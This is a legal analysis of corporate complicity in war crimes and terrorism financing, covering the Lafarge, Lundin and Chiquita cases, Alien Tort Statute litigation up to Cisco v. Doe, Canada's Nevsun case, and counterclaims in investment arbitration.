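A hypothetical sales director works for a company that sells aviation fuel to an air force. She has read UN reports that the air force's planes bomb villages, and she knows the next delivery will fuel more raids. She is horrified, but she signs the contract because it is valuable. If the law requires only knowledge that the fuel will help the pilots bomb villages, she is guilty. If it requires purpose, she is probably not guilty, because she wanted the money and would have been just as content if the planes had stayed on the ground. That result would change if her company wanted to build a depot on the site of one of the villages and she hoped the bombs would clear it.

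The British court that hanged Bruno Tesch for supplying Zyklon B required only knowledge, as the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda later did. The Rome Statute requires purpose, as did an American appeals court in 2009 when it rejected a civil suit against Talisman, a Canadian oil company that operated in Sudan during the same war as Lundin. Some lawyers read the Rome Statute less strictly, arguing that the accused must mean to give the help but need only know what crime it will serve. On that reading, the sales director would be guilty.

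France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, applied a knowledge test for complicity in its September 2021 ruling on the cement company Lafarge. According to the judges' statement, quoted by Mines and Communities, knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose is enough for complicity, even if the payer is only pursuing its business. For companies, this is a better rule than a strict purpose test, which would acquit almost all their managers. A knowledge test might make a war criminal of everyone who pays at a checkpoint, but the ruling partly addresses this risk by stressing that the recipient's purpose was exclusively criminal. Money paid to a government that bombs villages but also runs schools is harder to link to a particular crime.

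Sweden and the Netherlands require less than certain knowledge. The Swedish prosecutors allege that the Lundin executives understood how the army would fight or were at least indifferent to it. Dutch courts can convict someone who knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the crime would follow. Under such a rule, the sales director could be guilty even if she only suspected what the planes were doing and signed anyway.

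### Lafarge's cement plant in Syria

Lafarge, a French company and one of the world's largest cement makers, owned 98.7 percent of a Syrian subsidiary with a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria. As civil war spread, Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 but kept the plant running with Syrian employees. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), some of them told the court about snipers and checkpoints on the way to work, kidnappings for ransom, and threats of dismissal if they stayed away. Islamic State captured the plant in September 2014.

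Journalists reported in 2016 that Lafarge had been paying armed groups. That November, two campaigning organisations, Sherpa in France and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) in Germany, filed a criminal complaint together with eleven former employees. French law allows victims and certain associations to start a judicial investigation by filing such a complaint, even if a prosecutor is unwilling to begin one.

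On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. According to the court's press release (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026), payments to Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham totalled €5,593,897, mostly in 2013 and 2014. The money bought safe passage for workers and lorries, and some of it went to intermediaries or to suppliers that the groups controlled. The court also convicted Lafarge and four former executives of breaching international sanctions. It did not convict anyone of complicity in the groups' atrocities.

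Financing terrorism is much easier to prove than complicity. The prosecution had to show that the money reached terrorist groups and that the defendants knew where it was going, but it did not have to link a payment to a particular massacre. The judges accepted that the defendants did not share the groups' ideology, but held that the offence did not require them to.

The defendants said that the groups had extorted the money. The judges answered that the many emails in evidence showed no extortion and that Lafarge had been free to close the plant. The company had also gained from the arrangements, which cleared roads, secured raw materials and held off Turkish competitors. The American judges in the Farben case had reasoned similarly when they refused to excuse managers who acted on their own initiative. The Lafarge defendants also cited the influence of the French intelligence services,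 but the court found that nobody in the French state had asked the company to stay in Syria, and that such a request would not have been a defence.

Lafarge also argued that its subsidiary was a separate legal person. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who work for Sherpa and ECCHR, report in *An unprecedented verdict* that the court found the parent controlled the subsidiary's strategy, operations and finances, and that one executive had called the subsidiary a "paper structure". They describe this as piercing the corporate veil. The court may not have needed to do so, because it also found that the parent's own chief executive, Bruno Lafont, had approved the payments. A parent company that takes part in a crime through its own chief executive cannot avoid liability by relying on its subsidiary's separate existence.

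The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for financing terrorism. It imposed a further €4.57 million for the sanctions breaches, which the company owes jointly with the four executives. Lafont received six years in prison. His deputy Christian Herrault and Bruno Pescheux, a former head of the Syrian subsidiary, received five years each. Pescheux's successor, Frédéric Jolibois, received three years, two of them suspended. The two security managers and two Syrian intermediaries received between eighteen months and seven years.

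Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front. Lafarge and its subsidiary agreed to pay about $778 million, of which $687 million was forfeiture and the rest a fine. The total was more than a hundred times the French fines for much the same conduct. Justice Info calls the Paris judgment the first to find a company guilty of financing terrorism, which is true only if the American guilty plea is excluded.

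Swissinfo's *Lafarge appeals conviction for financing terrorism* reports that Lafarge and all eight other defendants have appealed. In France such an appeal leads to a new trial, so none of the convictions is final. Lafont and Herrault went to prison immediately after the verdict, but the appeal court released them on bail about six weeks later. They may not leave France, according to CemNet's *Former Lafarge executives released pending Syria terrorism appeal*.

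In a separate case, investigating judges charged Lafarge in 2018 with complicity in crimes against humanity. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024), the Paris appeal court cancelled the charge in 2019, the Court of Cassation reversed that decision in 2021, the appeal court confirmed the charge in 2022, and the Court of Cassation upheld it in January 2024. The judges were still investigating when the Paris court gave its verdict in April 2026. Lafarge therefore remains a suspect, and no trial court has decided whether it is guilty of this charge.

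The Syrian employees have gained little from either case. About 190 of them asked to join the terrorism trial as victims, but the court held that financing terrorism harms only the public interest, so individuals could not claim. In the other case, the Court of Cassation accepted Lafarge's argument that it could not be charged with endangering its Syrian staff because French labour law did not cover them, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. Financing terrorism has proved the easiest charge to prove but the least useful to the employees, who now depend on the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity.

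### Lundin Oil and Block 5A

In 1997 a subsidiary of the Swedish company Lundin Oil began exploring Block 5A, an area of about 30,000 square kilometres in what is now South Sudan. A local peace agreement had made southern forces, not the Sudanese army, responsible for security there. The company found oil in 1999, and the army moved in that May. About 12,000 people were killed while Lundin was operating in the area, according to an estimate cited in *Uppsala researcher testified about war crimes in Sudan* (Hulth, 2025).

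The prosecutors say that the army and its militia bombed civilians from transport planes, shot them from helicopters, and burned villages and crops to clear the way for oil exploration. They charged Ian Lundin, who then headed the company, and Alexandre Schneiter, a senior executive who later became its chief executive. The two men are accused of asking the government to put the army in charge of security, knowing that it would first have to take the area by force, and of then continuing to plan work in places the army did not yet control. Neither is accused of ordering an attack.

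Much of the argument concerns a 1999 weekly company report that mentioned a 50-kilometre security zone around the operations. A circle of that radius covers almost 8,000 square kilometres, about a quarter of the block. The prosecutors believe only an offensive could have secured so much land, according to Justice Info's *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives* (2026). They also rely on an agreement to build a road through an area the army had not yet secured. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister who had sat on the company's board, testified that nobody can build a road in territory the military does not control.

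Both men deny the charges. Justice Info's *Lundin’s defence makes their case* (2026) sets out their lawyers' reply in detail:

- Nobody has shown that the company ever sent the 50-kilometre demand to the government. The report may only have recorded what contractors wanted for their own staff, and it noted that the conditions had not been met.
- An offensive in May 1999 would have taken troops through flooded country in the rainy season.
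- Fighting in the area began before Lundin arrived and continued after it left.
- Lundin was one of several partners in the project, and Ian Lundin did not run its daily operations.
- Of the 32 complainants, 19 described events outside the times or places in the indictment.

The lawyers also argue that the company needed peace, since it had to stop work whenever fighting broke out. That is true, but a company that needs peace may be glad for an army to impose it. Their argument about causation is stronger. The prosecution has to connect a request by the company to a government decision, then to an order to the army or militia, and finally to particular attacks. The prosecutors replied that the men had assisted senior figures in the regime, not the individual soldiers. They also accept that there is no evidence of written or oral orders to the militias. Whether the help was close enough to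 the crimes may well decide the case.

The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. They also want to confiscate the company's gains. Published figures for this claim differ because the prosecutors have changed it. In 2018 they told the company that they might seek SEK 3.28 billion. In the November 2021 indictment, they asked for SEK 1.39 billion, which they presented as the current value of a SEK 720 million profit on the sale of the business in 2003. Before the trial they raised the claim to SEK 2.38 billion, or about $218 million at the time, according to Energy Voice. The company, now a renewable energy business called Orrön Energy, disputes the amount and the method.

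The trial, the longest in Swedish history, ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026. The judges had planned to give judgment on 3 December but needed more time to write it. Stockholm District Court's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) sets the new date as 17 February 2027. The losing side can appeal.

### Two Dutch traders

Prosecutors in the Netherlands have won final convictions for complicity in war crimes against two businessmen. In the 1980s, Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical with uses in the textile industry. Iraq made it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and Kurds. An appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court shortened the sentence slightly in 2009. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not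 proved he knew that Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

Guus Kouwenhoven ran timber companies in Liberia while Charles Taylor was president. In 2006 a Dutch court convicted him of breaking a UN arms embargo but acquitted him of war crimes. An appeal court acquitted him of everything in 2008, and the Supreme Court ordered a new appeal hearing in 2010. In 2017 another appeal court sentenced him to 19 years for supplying weapons to Taylor's forces and for complicity in their war crimes. It found that he had let the fighters use his companies' staff and vehicles and had accepted the likelihood that they would commit atrocities. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. By then he was in South Africa, where a magistrate refused in 2020 to extradite him.

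Their cases are simpler than Lundin's because both men supplied something the perpetrators used directly. Both also controlled their own businesses, so the courts did not have to work out who in a large organisation had known what. In this respect they are more like Tesch than the directors of IG Farben.

### Chiquita's managers in Colombia

In the Colombian case, the host state brought the prosecution. Between 1997 and 2004, the American banana company Chiquita paid about $1.7 million through its Colombian subsidiary to the AUC, a federation of right-wing paramilitaries that murdered trade unionists and villagers. In 2007 Chiquita pleaded guilty in the United States to dealing with a terrorist organisation and paid a $25 million fine. An American jury later held it liable in a civil suit.

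No individual had gone to prison over the payments when a Colombian court sentenced seven former executives in July 2025 to just over eleven years each, with fines. They were convicted of aggravated conspiracy, which covers financing an armed group, rather than complicity in the murders. Prosecutors had nevertheless classed the payments as a crime against humanity in 2017, which kept time limits from ending the case. The decision was open to appeal, and foreign defendants may not serve their sentences unless their own countries extradite them.

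### Delay, cost and the choice of cases

The Paris judgment came more than 11 years after Lafarge's last payments. The first Colombian judgment came 21 years after the payments in that case ended, and the Lundin judgment will come almost 24 years after the last events in the indictment. Kouwenhoven's first trial was quick, but his conviction did not become final until 15 years after Taylor lost power. Delay harms both sides. In the Lundin trial, complainants mixed up dates, company witnesses could not remember meetings, and each side used the other's lapses against it.

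Such cases are also very expensive. The Swedish investigation began in 2010 and produced a report of more than 80,000 pages. Orrön Energy has asked the Stockholm court for SEK 819 million, about €76 million, to cover its own and the two men's defence costs. That is more than the SEK 720 million profit on which the confiscation claim is based, before adjusting for inflation. If the court acquits, Swedish taxpayers may have to pay much of the defence costs. Few prosecutors' offices could run more than one or two such cases at once, and a poor host state could hardly run any.

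Cases depend heavily on who has the evidence and who wants it used. The Paris judges said that Lafarge's payments would probably have stayed hidden without campaigners and Syrian journalists. Politics also matters. The European cases involve Islamic State, Saddam Hussein, Charles Taylor and Omar al-Bashir's Sudan, none of which had powerful allies in the prosecuting country by the time of trial. Prosecuting a company that armed a close ally would better test whether the law applies evenly. ECCHR is already pursuing a case over French arms exports connected with the war in Yemen.

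Companies have mostly escaped conviction for international crimes. Lafarge is the only company convicted after a trial in these cases, and it was convicted of financing terrorism and breaching sanctions. In the other cases, individuals faced prison, and some of them lived in countries that would not or might not extradite them.

Nobody has measured whether the prosecutions deter anyone. The French fines together roughly equal what Lafarge paid the armed groups, which is little for a multinational. The American penalty was far heavier. Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026) notes that shares in Holcim, the Swiss group that now owns Lafarge, opened 0.7 percent higher the day after the verdict. This suggests that the French fines did not frighten investors, though the evidence is weak because they had probably long expected the verdict. Prison may worry executives more than any fine,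 since they would have to serve the sentence themselves.

Clingendael's *From Sudan to Stockholm* (2025), a Dutch policy brief, predicts that the Lundin case will push companies to study local conflicts much more closely before they invest. It also recommends that companies from different countries face similar legal exposure. This matters because the companies most afraid of prosecution are likely to leave a war zone first, making it more profitable for the rest to stay. The Hague appeal court found that van Anraat kept supplying Iraq when many, if not all, other companies had withdrawn. Swedish prosecutors say Lundin saw the danger in Sudan as an advantage because it kept competitors away.

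## Civil suits against companies for breaches of international law

Victims can sue a company themselves instead of waiting for a prosecutor. Most suits rest on national law, as the Zambian and Brazilian claims against mining groups did. In the United States, however, an eighteenth-century statute let foreigners sue for breaches of international law itself. From the 1990s until June 2026, American courts were the main place lawyers argued about whether international law binds companies.

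### The Alien Tort Statute

In the 1780s someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. Both governments were offended, and the United States had no federal court that could hear such cases. In 1789 the first Congress gave the new federal courts jurisdiction over civil suits by foreigners for a tort (a civil wrong) "committed in violation of the law of nations", as international law was then called.

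The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) recounts how the Alien Tort Statute came to be used against companies. The statute was hardly used for nearly 200 years. In 1980 an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan father to sue a Paraguayan official under it for torturing his son to death. Other victims followed, and in the 1990s some began to sue companies, usually for helping a government commit abuses. Villagers from Myanmar, for example, sued the American oil company Unocal in 1996 over forced labour imposed by soldiers guarding a gas pipeline.

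The statute lets courts hear these suits but does not specify which wrongs a foreigner may sue for. A claimant also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring the particular claim. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could recognise a few new causes of action and set out two steps for doing so. First, the international rule had to be as definite and widely accepted as the rules against three offences that lawyers knew in 1789: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conducts, which are official promises of safe passage. Judges then had to consider whether allowing the claim would be prudent, given its effect on foreign policy and Congress's inaction. The arbitrary detention claim in *Sosa* failed at the first step.

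### Kiobel against Flomo

In a footnote in *Sosa*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether international law extends liability for a given offence to private defendants such as companies. The appeals courts disagreed about how to do this.

In *Kiobel*, Nigerians accused companies in the Shell group of helping the Nigerian military kill and torture people who protested against oil production. In 2010 a New York appeals court dismissed the case. Two of the three judges reasoned that international law itself determines who can be liable, and that no international tribunal had ever held a company liable for breaching customary international law. They relied heavily on the fact that only individuals had stood trial at Nuremberg. The third judge, Pierre Leval, would have dismissed the case for other reasons, but he argued that international law forbids certain conduct and leaves each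 state to decide who must compensate the victims.

A Chicago appeals court agreed with Leval the following year in *Flomo*, in which Liberian children sued the tyre company Firestone over hazardous work on its rubber plantation. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a rule can exist even if nobody has yet enforced it against a company. He cited the Allies' break-up of German companies as a precedent, but a weak one, since the Allies seized IG Farben's property without a trial. His better argument was that national law can decide whether victims may sue a company or only its employees, because that is a question of remedy. The children still lost, because he found no sufficiently definite international rule on harmful child labour.

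*Flomo* helped people who wanted to sue companies, but it is weak evidence that international law binds companies directly. If national law determines whether the company must pay, the company's liability comes at least partly from national law. Posner's reasoning holds even if international law binds only the employees.

### The Supreme Court narrows the statute

The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement in *Kiobel*, but then asked the lawyers to argue whether the statute covers conduct outside the United States. In 2013 it held that the statute presumptively does not. A claim could overcome that presumption only if it was connected strongly enough to American territory, and a company's mere presence in the country did not suffice. The number of new suits fell steeply.

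In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), thousands of foreign victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of handling money for the groups responsible. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that foreign companies cannot be sued under the Alien Tort Statute. Some of the majority doubted that international law makes companies liable at all, but the Court based its decision on the risk to foreign relations and on deference to Congress.

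In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians who said traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast sued Nestlé's American subsidiary and the trading company Cargill for buying from and supporting the farms. The Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States did not make this a domestic case. In separate opinions, five justices said American companies were not immune from such suits. A claim could therefore still succeed against an American company if enough of its harmful conduct had taken place in the United States, and the plaintiffs in *Cisco* believed they had such a claim.

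### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or are relatives of practitioners who disappeared. According to their complaint, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find Falun Gong members through their internet use. Chinese engineers could not yet build one, so the party invited American companies to submit designs.

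The plaintiffs allege that Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, campaigned for the work. Its executives met Chinese leaders, and its sales brochures described its products as useful for *douzheng*, the party's term for violent struggle against its enemies. After Cisco won contracts, its engineers in San Jose allegedly designed a system that recognised patterns in Falun Gong members' internet activity, identified individual users and shared the results with the authorities. The system also stored details of members' families, which interrogators used to threaten members into renouncing their beliefs. Cisco later added video surveillance with facial recognition. The company has denied the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

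The suit began in 2011 and accused Cisco of aiding seven violations of international law, including torture, forced labour and crimes against humanity. A district court dismissed it in 2014 and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended it by six votes to three, holding that courts may not create any new causes of action under the statute.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion starts from two concerns that the Court treated in *Sosa* as reasons for caution. Suits about international law nearly always affect foreign policy, since even a case against an American company usually requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. And the power to create causes of action belongs to Congress. Since *Sosa*, Barrett wrote, the Court has held in other areas that "a single sound reason" to defer to Congress is enough to stop judges from creating a right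 to sue. These cases always present at least one such reason, so no new claim could pass. She added that the Supreme Court itself had never approved a new cause of action under the statute, so nobody could reasonably have relied on one.

Barrett also cited the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 as a reason to defer. The act gives victims of torture and relatives of people killed unlawfully an express right to sue, and she treated it as Congress's alternative to suits under the older statute. This argument is weak when the defendant is a company, because the act covers only torture and extrajudicial killing, and the Court held in 2012 that only human beings can be sued under it.

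Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, a law firm's summary, also concludes that the ruling essentially overturns *Sosa*. Sotomayor noted that the Court had turned against judge-made rights to sue before 2004, so it had already considered and rejected that objection when it decided *Sosa* that year. She would have judged the foreign-policy risk case by case. She thought the risk looked small here because American governments had long condemned the persecution of Falun Gong and China had not filed an objection.

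She also had historical evidence that the first Congress had more than three offences in mind. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, and the attorney general both wrote that foreigners could sue Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French territory. None of those cases involved pirates, ambassadors or safe conducts. The majority did not discuss these opinions. It answered more generally that judges in 1789 thought they were finding such rights in existing law, while modern judges know they are creating them. That explains why the majority distrusts new claims, but it fits poorly with its decision to keep the three old ones.

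One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. The act imposes liability on anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, and eight justices held that this does not include people who merely aid the torturer. Only Sotomayor disagreed, reading "subjects" to include supplying tools for the torture or information about the victim's weaknesses.

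### What survives, and what the Court did not decide

Foreigners can still sue under the Alien Tort Statute for the three old offences (piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors), but these seldom involve modern companies. Under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, victims can still sue a person who tortured them, and probably one who ordered the torture.

In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, an American military contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis for its part in their torture at the Abu Ghraib prison. An appeals court in Richmond upheld the verdict, but in August 2026, soon after the *Cisco* ruling, it struck the verdict down because of that ruling, according to a press release that Isenberg (2026) republished in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*.

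*Cisco* decided who may sue in American courts and left open whether international law binds companies. In the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law clearly forbids all seven abuses and recognises liability for aiding them. Sotomayor inferred that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated international law if the allegations were true. Her inference goes too far as a statement of the law, because a defendant may leave a point unargued when it expects to win on another. The disagreement between *Kiobel* and *Flomo* therefore remains unresolved, though American judges now have little occasion to resolve it. Congress could reopen the courts to such suits with an ordinary statute.

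Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, make the case for the ruling from a defence lawyer's point of view. These suits were expensive and could last for years whatever their merits. *Cisco* went on for 15 years without reaching trial. But the delay also harmed the plaintiffs, and most of it came from uncertainty about what the statute allowed.

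### How much money the suits produced

The dissent in *Cisco* cites a 2022 study by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle that found only 300 suits in the statute's history. Fifty-two succeeded, and courts dismissed the other 248, more than a third of them because the plaintiffs had not identified a sufficiently clear rule of international law.

Judgments against companies were much rarer still. Many of the successful cases were against individuals, such as the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, who did not defend themselves at trial and never paid. One of the few large awards against a company came in 2008, when a Florida judge ordered Curaçao Drydock, which had stopped defending the case, to pay $80 million to three Cubans it had forced to repair ships.

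The U.S. Supreme Court majority acknowledged that far more plaintiffs had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars, than final judgments. Unocal settled in 2005 for an undisclosed sum, and Shell paid $15.5 million in 2009 to settle a case related to *Kiobel*. Counting judgments alone therefore understates what the statute achieved. Companies paid because they faced a real risk of losing, and *Cisco* has removed most of that risk.

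### Nevsun in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada had moved in the opposite direction in *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020). Three Eritreans said that their country's military service had conscripted them indefinitely and forced them to work at the Bisha mine, and that they suffered violent and degrading treatment there. Nevsun, based in British Columbia, owned 60 percent of the mine in a joint venture with the Eritrean government, according to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Supreme Court of Canada rules that Nevsun Resources might owe damages*. The workers sued Nevsun for ordinary torts such as battery and negligence, and for breaches of customary international law.

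Nevsun asked the courts to throw out the customary law claims before trial. It had to show that the claims were plainly bound to fail, and it lost by five votes to four.

Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for the majority, reasoned that customary international law automatically becomes part of Canada's judge-made common law unless a statute conflicts with it. The bans on slavery, forced labour, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity are customary rules, and most or all of them are peremptory. Some customary rules, such as those on making treaties, can apply only between states, but Abella saw no reason in principle to exempt companies from rules that prohibit conduct regardless of who commits it. Since Canadian law generally provides a remedy for every right, a trial judge might create new torts or award damages directly for the breach of international law. She thought the existing torts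 might be inadequate because slavery is worse than a combination of assault and unlawful confinement.

Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe objected that a customary rule must be unequivocal. They wrote that the majority relied mainly on one essay by an American professor, Harold Koh, for the claim that companies can be liable. They knew of no case anywhere in which a court had held a company civilly liable for breaching customary international law, although the Curaçao judgment arguably was one. They also argued that a ban on slavery does not itself require a civil remedy, since a state can enforce it through criminal law. They considered creating a right to sue a job for Parliament, much as Barrett later said it was for Congress. They added that the workers had not asked for damages directly under customary law. The workers' written argument had asked for new torts and denied that a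 breach of international law automatically gives a right to sue.

Justices Suzanne Côté and Michael Moldaver agreed with Brown and Rowe about customary law. They would also have dismissed the customary law claims because deciding them required a Canadian court to judge the conduct of the Eritrean state. The other seven judges rejected that objection.

The dissenters were more persuasive about existing practice, but the majority needed to show only that the claims were arguable, and they were. The Supreme Court of Canada left a trial judge to decide whether Nevsun itself owed the duties that the workers invoked. A ruling for the workers would have given the three questions clear answers: customary law bound the company, the victims could invoke it, and a national court would enforce it without a statute.

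Nevsun, by then owned by a Chinese mining group, settled in October 2020 on confidential terms, so no trial took place. No Canadian court appears to have held a company liable under customary international law since then, and claimants may struggle to get a hearing. In *Nevsun* the company had stopped disputing that British Columbia was the right place for the case. But in November 2024 an Ontario judge declined to hear claims by Tanzanians against Barrick Gold over killings by police at its North Mara mine, ruling that the case belonged in Tanzania.

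### Claims under ordinary national law

Lawyers in the United States began looking for alternatives long before *Cisco*. The main one is to sue under the ordinary law of negligence or complicity of the country where the events took place or where the company acted. An American court can often apply foreign law to a defendant within its jurisdiction. Claimants who take this route don't have to prove that international law binds companies.

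Families of people murdered by Colombian paramilitaries sued Chiquita, the banana company that had paid the paramilitaries. After *Kiobel*, an appeals court dismissed their claims under the Alien Tort Statute, but claims under Colombian law remained. In June 2024 a Florida jury awarded $38.3 million to the families of eight victims. ABC17 News' *Chiquita found liable for financing paramilitary group* reports that the jury found Chiquita had knowingly given the paramilitaries enough help to create a foreseeable risk of harm. Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026) calls the verdict the first in which an American jury held a major American company liable for human rights abuses abroad.

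This was a bellwether trial, meant to guide the outcome of many similar claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chiquita Liable for Financing Colombian Paramilitary Death Squads* explains that hundreds of other claims had already been filed, but Colombian time limits barred people who had relied on a class action instead of suing in their own names.

Chiquita's appeal shows that such verdicts can be vulnerable to reversal. Bolado (2025) reports in *Chiquita Wants New Trial In $38M Paramilitary Case* that the company argued the trial judge had given the jury a "watered-down causation standard". The judge had needed to fill gaps in Colombian law. Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026) reports that two appeal judges suggested at a January 2026 hearing that he might have wrongly used federal rules instead of Florida's. Freshfields thought the judges'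 tone pointed to a possible reversal.

The case against the French bank BNP Paribas rests on Swiss law. In October 2025 a New York jury found that the bank had assisted the Sudanese government's abuses between 1997 and 2011 by handling its transactions. The plaintiffs' law firm, DiCello Levitt, lists awards of $6.7 million, $7.3 million and $6.75 million to three Sudanese refugees, or $20.75 million in all. BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions, including those on Sudan.

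Swiss law probably helped the refugees. According to Hausfeld's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, another account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the court let their claims proceed in 2021 because they had plausibly alleged that the bank "knew or should have known" it was fueling genocide. Under the Alien Tort Statute, the Talisman ruling would have required them to prove that the bank acted with the purpose of aiding the abuses. An ordinary national statute can therefore be stricter on companies than international law.

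Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to set the verdict aside in January 2026. The bank appealed. In its statement *Sudan Litigation* (2025, since updated), BNP Paribas argues that Swiss and European law permitted its transactions, which financed trade in goods such as cotton, oil and grain, and that the judge wrongly kept evidence of this from the jury. It also denies that its services caused the plaintiffs' injuries. By the end of August 2026, the plaintiffs had responded, and BNP Paribas said in *Litige Soudan* (2026) that it would soon reply.

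The causation argument is serious, because a bank that finances a government's oil exports is less directly connected to an attack on a village than a company that pays the attackers. But a government under sanctions has few banks to choose from, so a large bank's help matters more.

The Swiss and American governments both filed briefs supporting the bank. Switzerland objects to an American court imposing liability under Swiss law for conduct it says was lawful in Switzerland. Relying on national law has not avoided the diplomatic friction that worried the majority in *Cisco*. Thousands of other refugees also have claims against the bank. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It’s Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that Hellerstein has delayed those claims pending the appeal. He has said he will try them individually even if the verdict survives, so each refugee may still have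 to prove how the bank's help harmed them.

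## Investor obligations and counterclaims in investment arbitration

Unlike the refugees suing BNP Paribas, foreign investors often have an international tribunal that will hear their claims. More than 2,000 treaties let a company from one state bring a claim against another state before arbitrators, who act as judges for that one case. Since the company has to appear before the arbitrators to win its money, some states have asked them to make it pay for pollution or other harm. Lawyers call a state's claim against the investor in the same arbitration a counterclaim.

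### How a company gets the right to sue

In a typical investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Each also makes a standing offer to arbitrate with investors from the other state. An oil company that believes its host state has seized its oilfield can accept the offer by filing a claim. Many cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body set up under a 1965 convention. If the company wins there, it can ask courts in any state that has joined the convention to enforce the award.

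The company did not sign the investment treaty, but it can accept the treaty's offer of arbitration only on the treaty's terms. If the treaty requires six months of negotiation first, or lets the arbitrators hear the host state's counterclaims about the investment, the company agrees to those terms by filing a claim. As with seabed mining licences, this does not depend on whether companies are subjects of international law.

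A condition of this kind binds only a company that chooses to sue, so it is not a direct obligation. States could also agree on duties that bind every investor the treaty covers, whether or not it files a claim. They have seldom done so, despite the argument that companies with enforceable rights should have duties too. According to *Counterclaims and the Rule of Law in Investment Arbitration*, investment treaties, with few exceptions, create no investor obligations that a state can sue on.

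### Whether the investor consented

To win a counterclaim, a state must show that the investor consented to it, that it is connected with the investor's claim, that the investor broke a legal duty, and that the arbitrators can order a remedy. *Procedural requirements for counterclaims under the ICSID Convention* explains that the state's consent is rarely in doubt because the state files the counterclaim. The investor's consent is harder to establish and depends mainly on the wording of the arbitration clause the investor accepted.

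*Counterclaims in Investor-State Arbitration* (Kryvoi, 2015) found that a clause offering arbitration only for disputes about the state's obligations is a serious obstacle to counterclaims. The treaty in *Roussalis v. Romania* had such a clause, and in 2011 most of the arbitrators refused to hear Romania's counterclaim. The arbitrator Michael Reisman disagreed, arguing that states which choose ICSID arbitration also choose Article 46 of its convention, which provides for counterclaims, and that the investor accepts this by filing. He added that refusing a counterclaim sends the state to its own courts, where the investor becomes the defendant in the system it had tried to avoid. If the investor loses there, it may start another arbitration.

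Reisman's practical point is strong, but his legal argument is nearly circular. Article 46 covers only counterclaims "within the scope of the consent of the parties", so it cannot create consent that is missing from the treaty.

The treaty between Spain and Argentina was worded much more broadly. It covered disputes in connection with investments and allowed either side to bring them to arbitration, so the arbitrators in *Urbaser v. Argentina* accepted that they could hear Argentina's counterclaim against a Spanish water company.

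The free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic falls between these two. One article refers broadly to "an investment dispute", but the next allows only claims that the respondent, defined as a state, has broken its obligations. In *Aven v. Costa Rica*, the arbitrators still thought the wording wide enough for counterclaims. ICSID's *Final Award* (2018) records one argument for this reading, which is that the agreement forbids a state to base a counterclaim on an investor's insurance payments, a rule that would be pointless if states could not bring counterclaims at all. The investors replied that the United States had included this clause in its model treaties since the early 1980s. The arbitrators' reading was generous, and another tribunal could easily reject it.

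A state and an investor can also avoid the problem by agreeing to a counterclaim after the dispute has begun. Ecuador and the American oil company Burlington did this in May 2011. Burlington promised not to object to the tribunal's jurisdiction. In return, Ecuador gave up the right to bring the same claims against Burlington or its sister companies anywhere else.

### Connection with the investor's claim

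Article 46 also requires a counterclaim to arise "directly out of the subject-matter of the dispute". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Three Recent Decisions Further Shaping Investment Treaty Case Law on Counterclaims* (2015) notes that this is relatively easy to judge when the dispute is over a contract. If the investor claims that the state broke the contract, the state can counterclaim that the investor broke it first.

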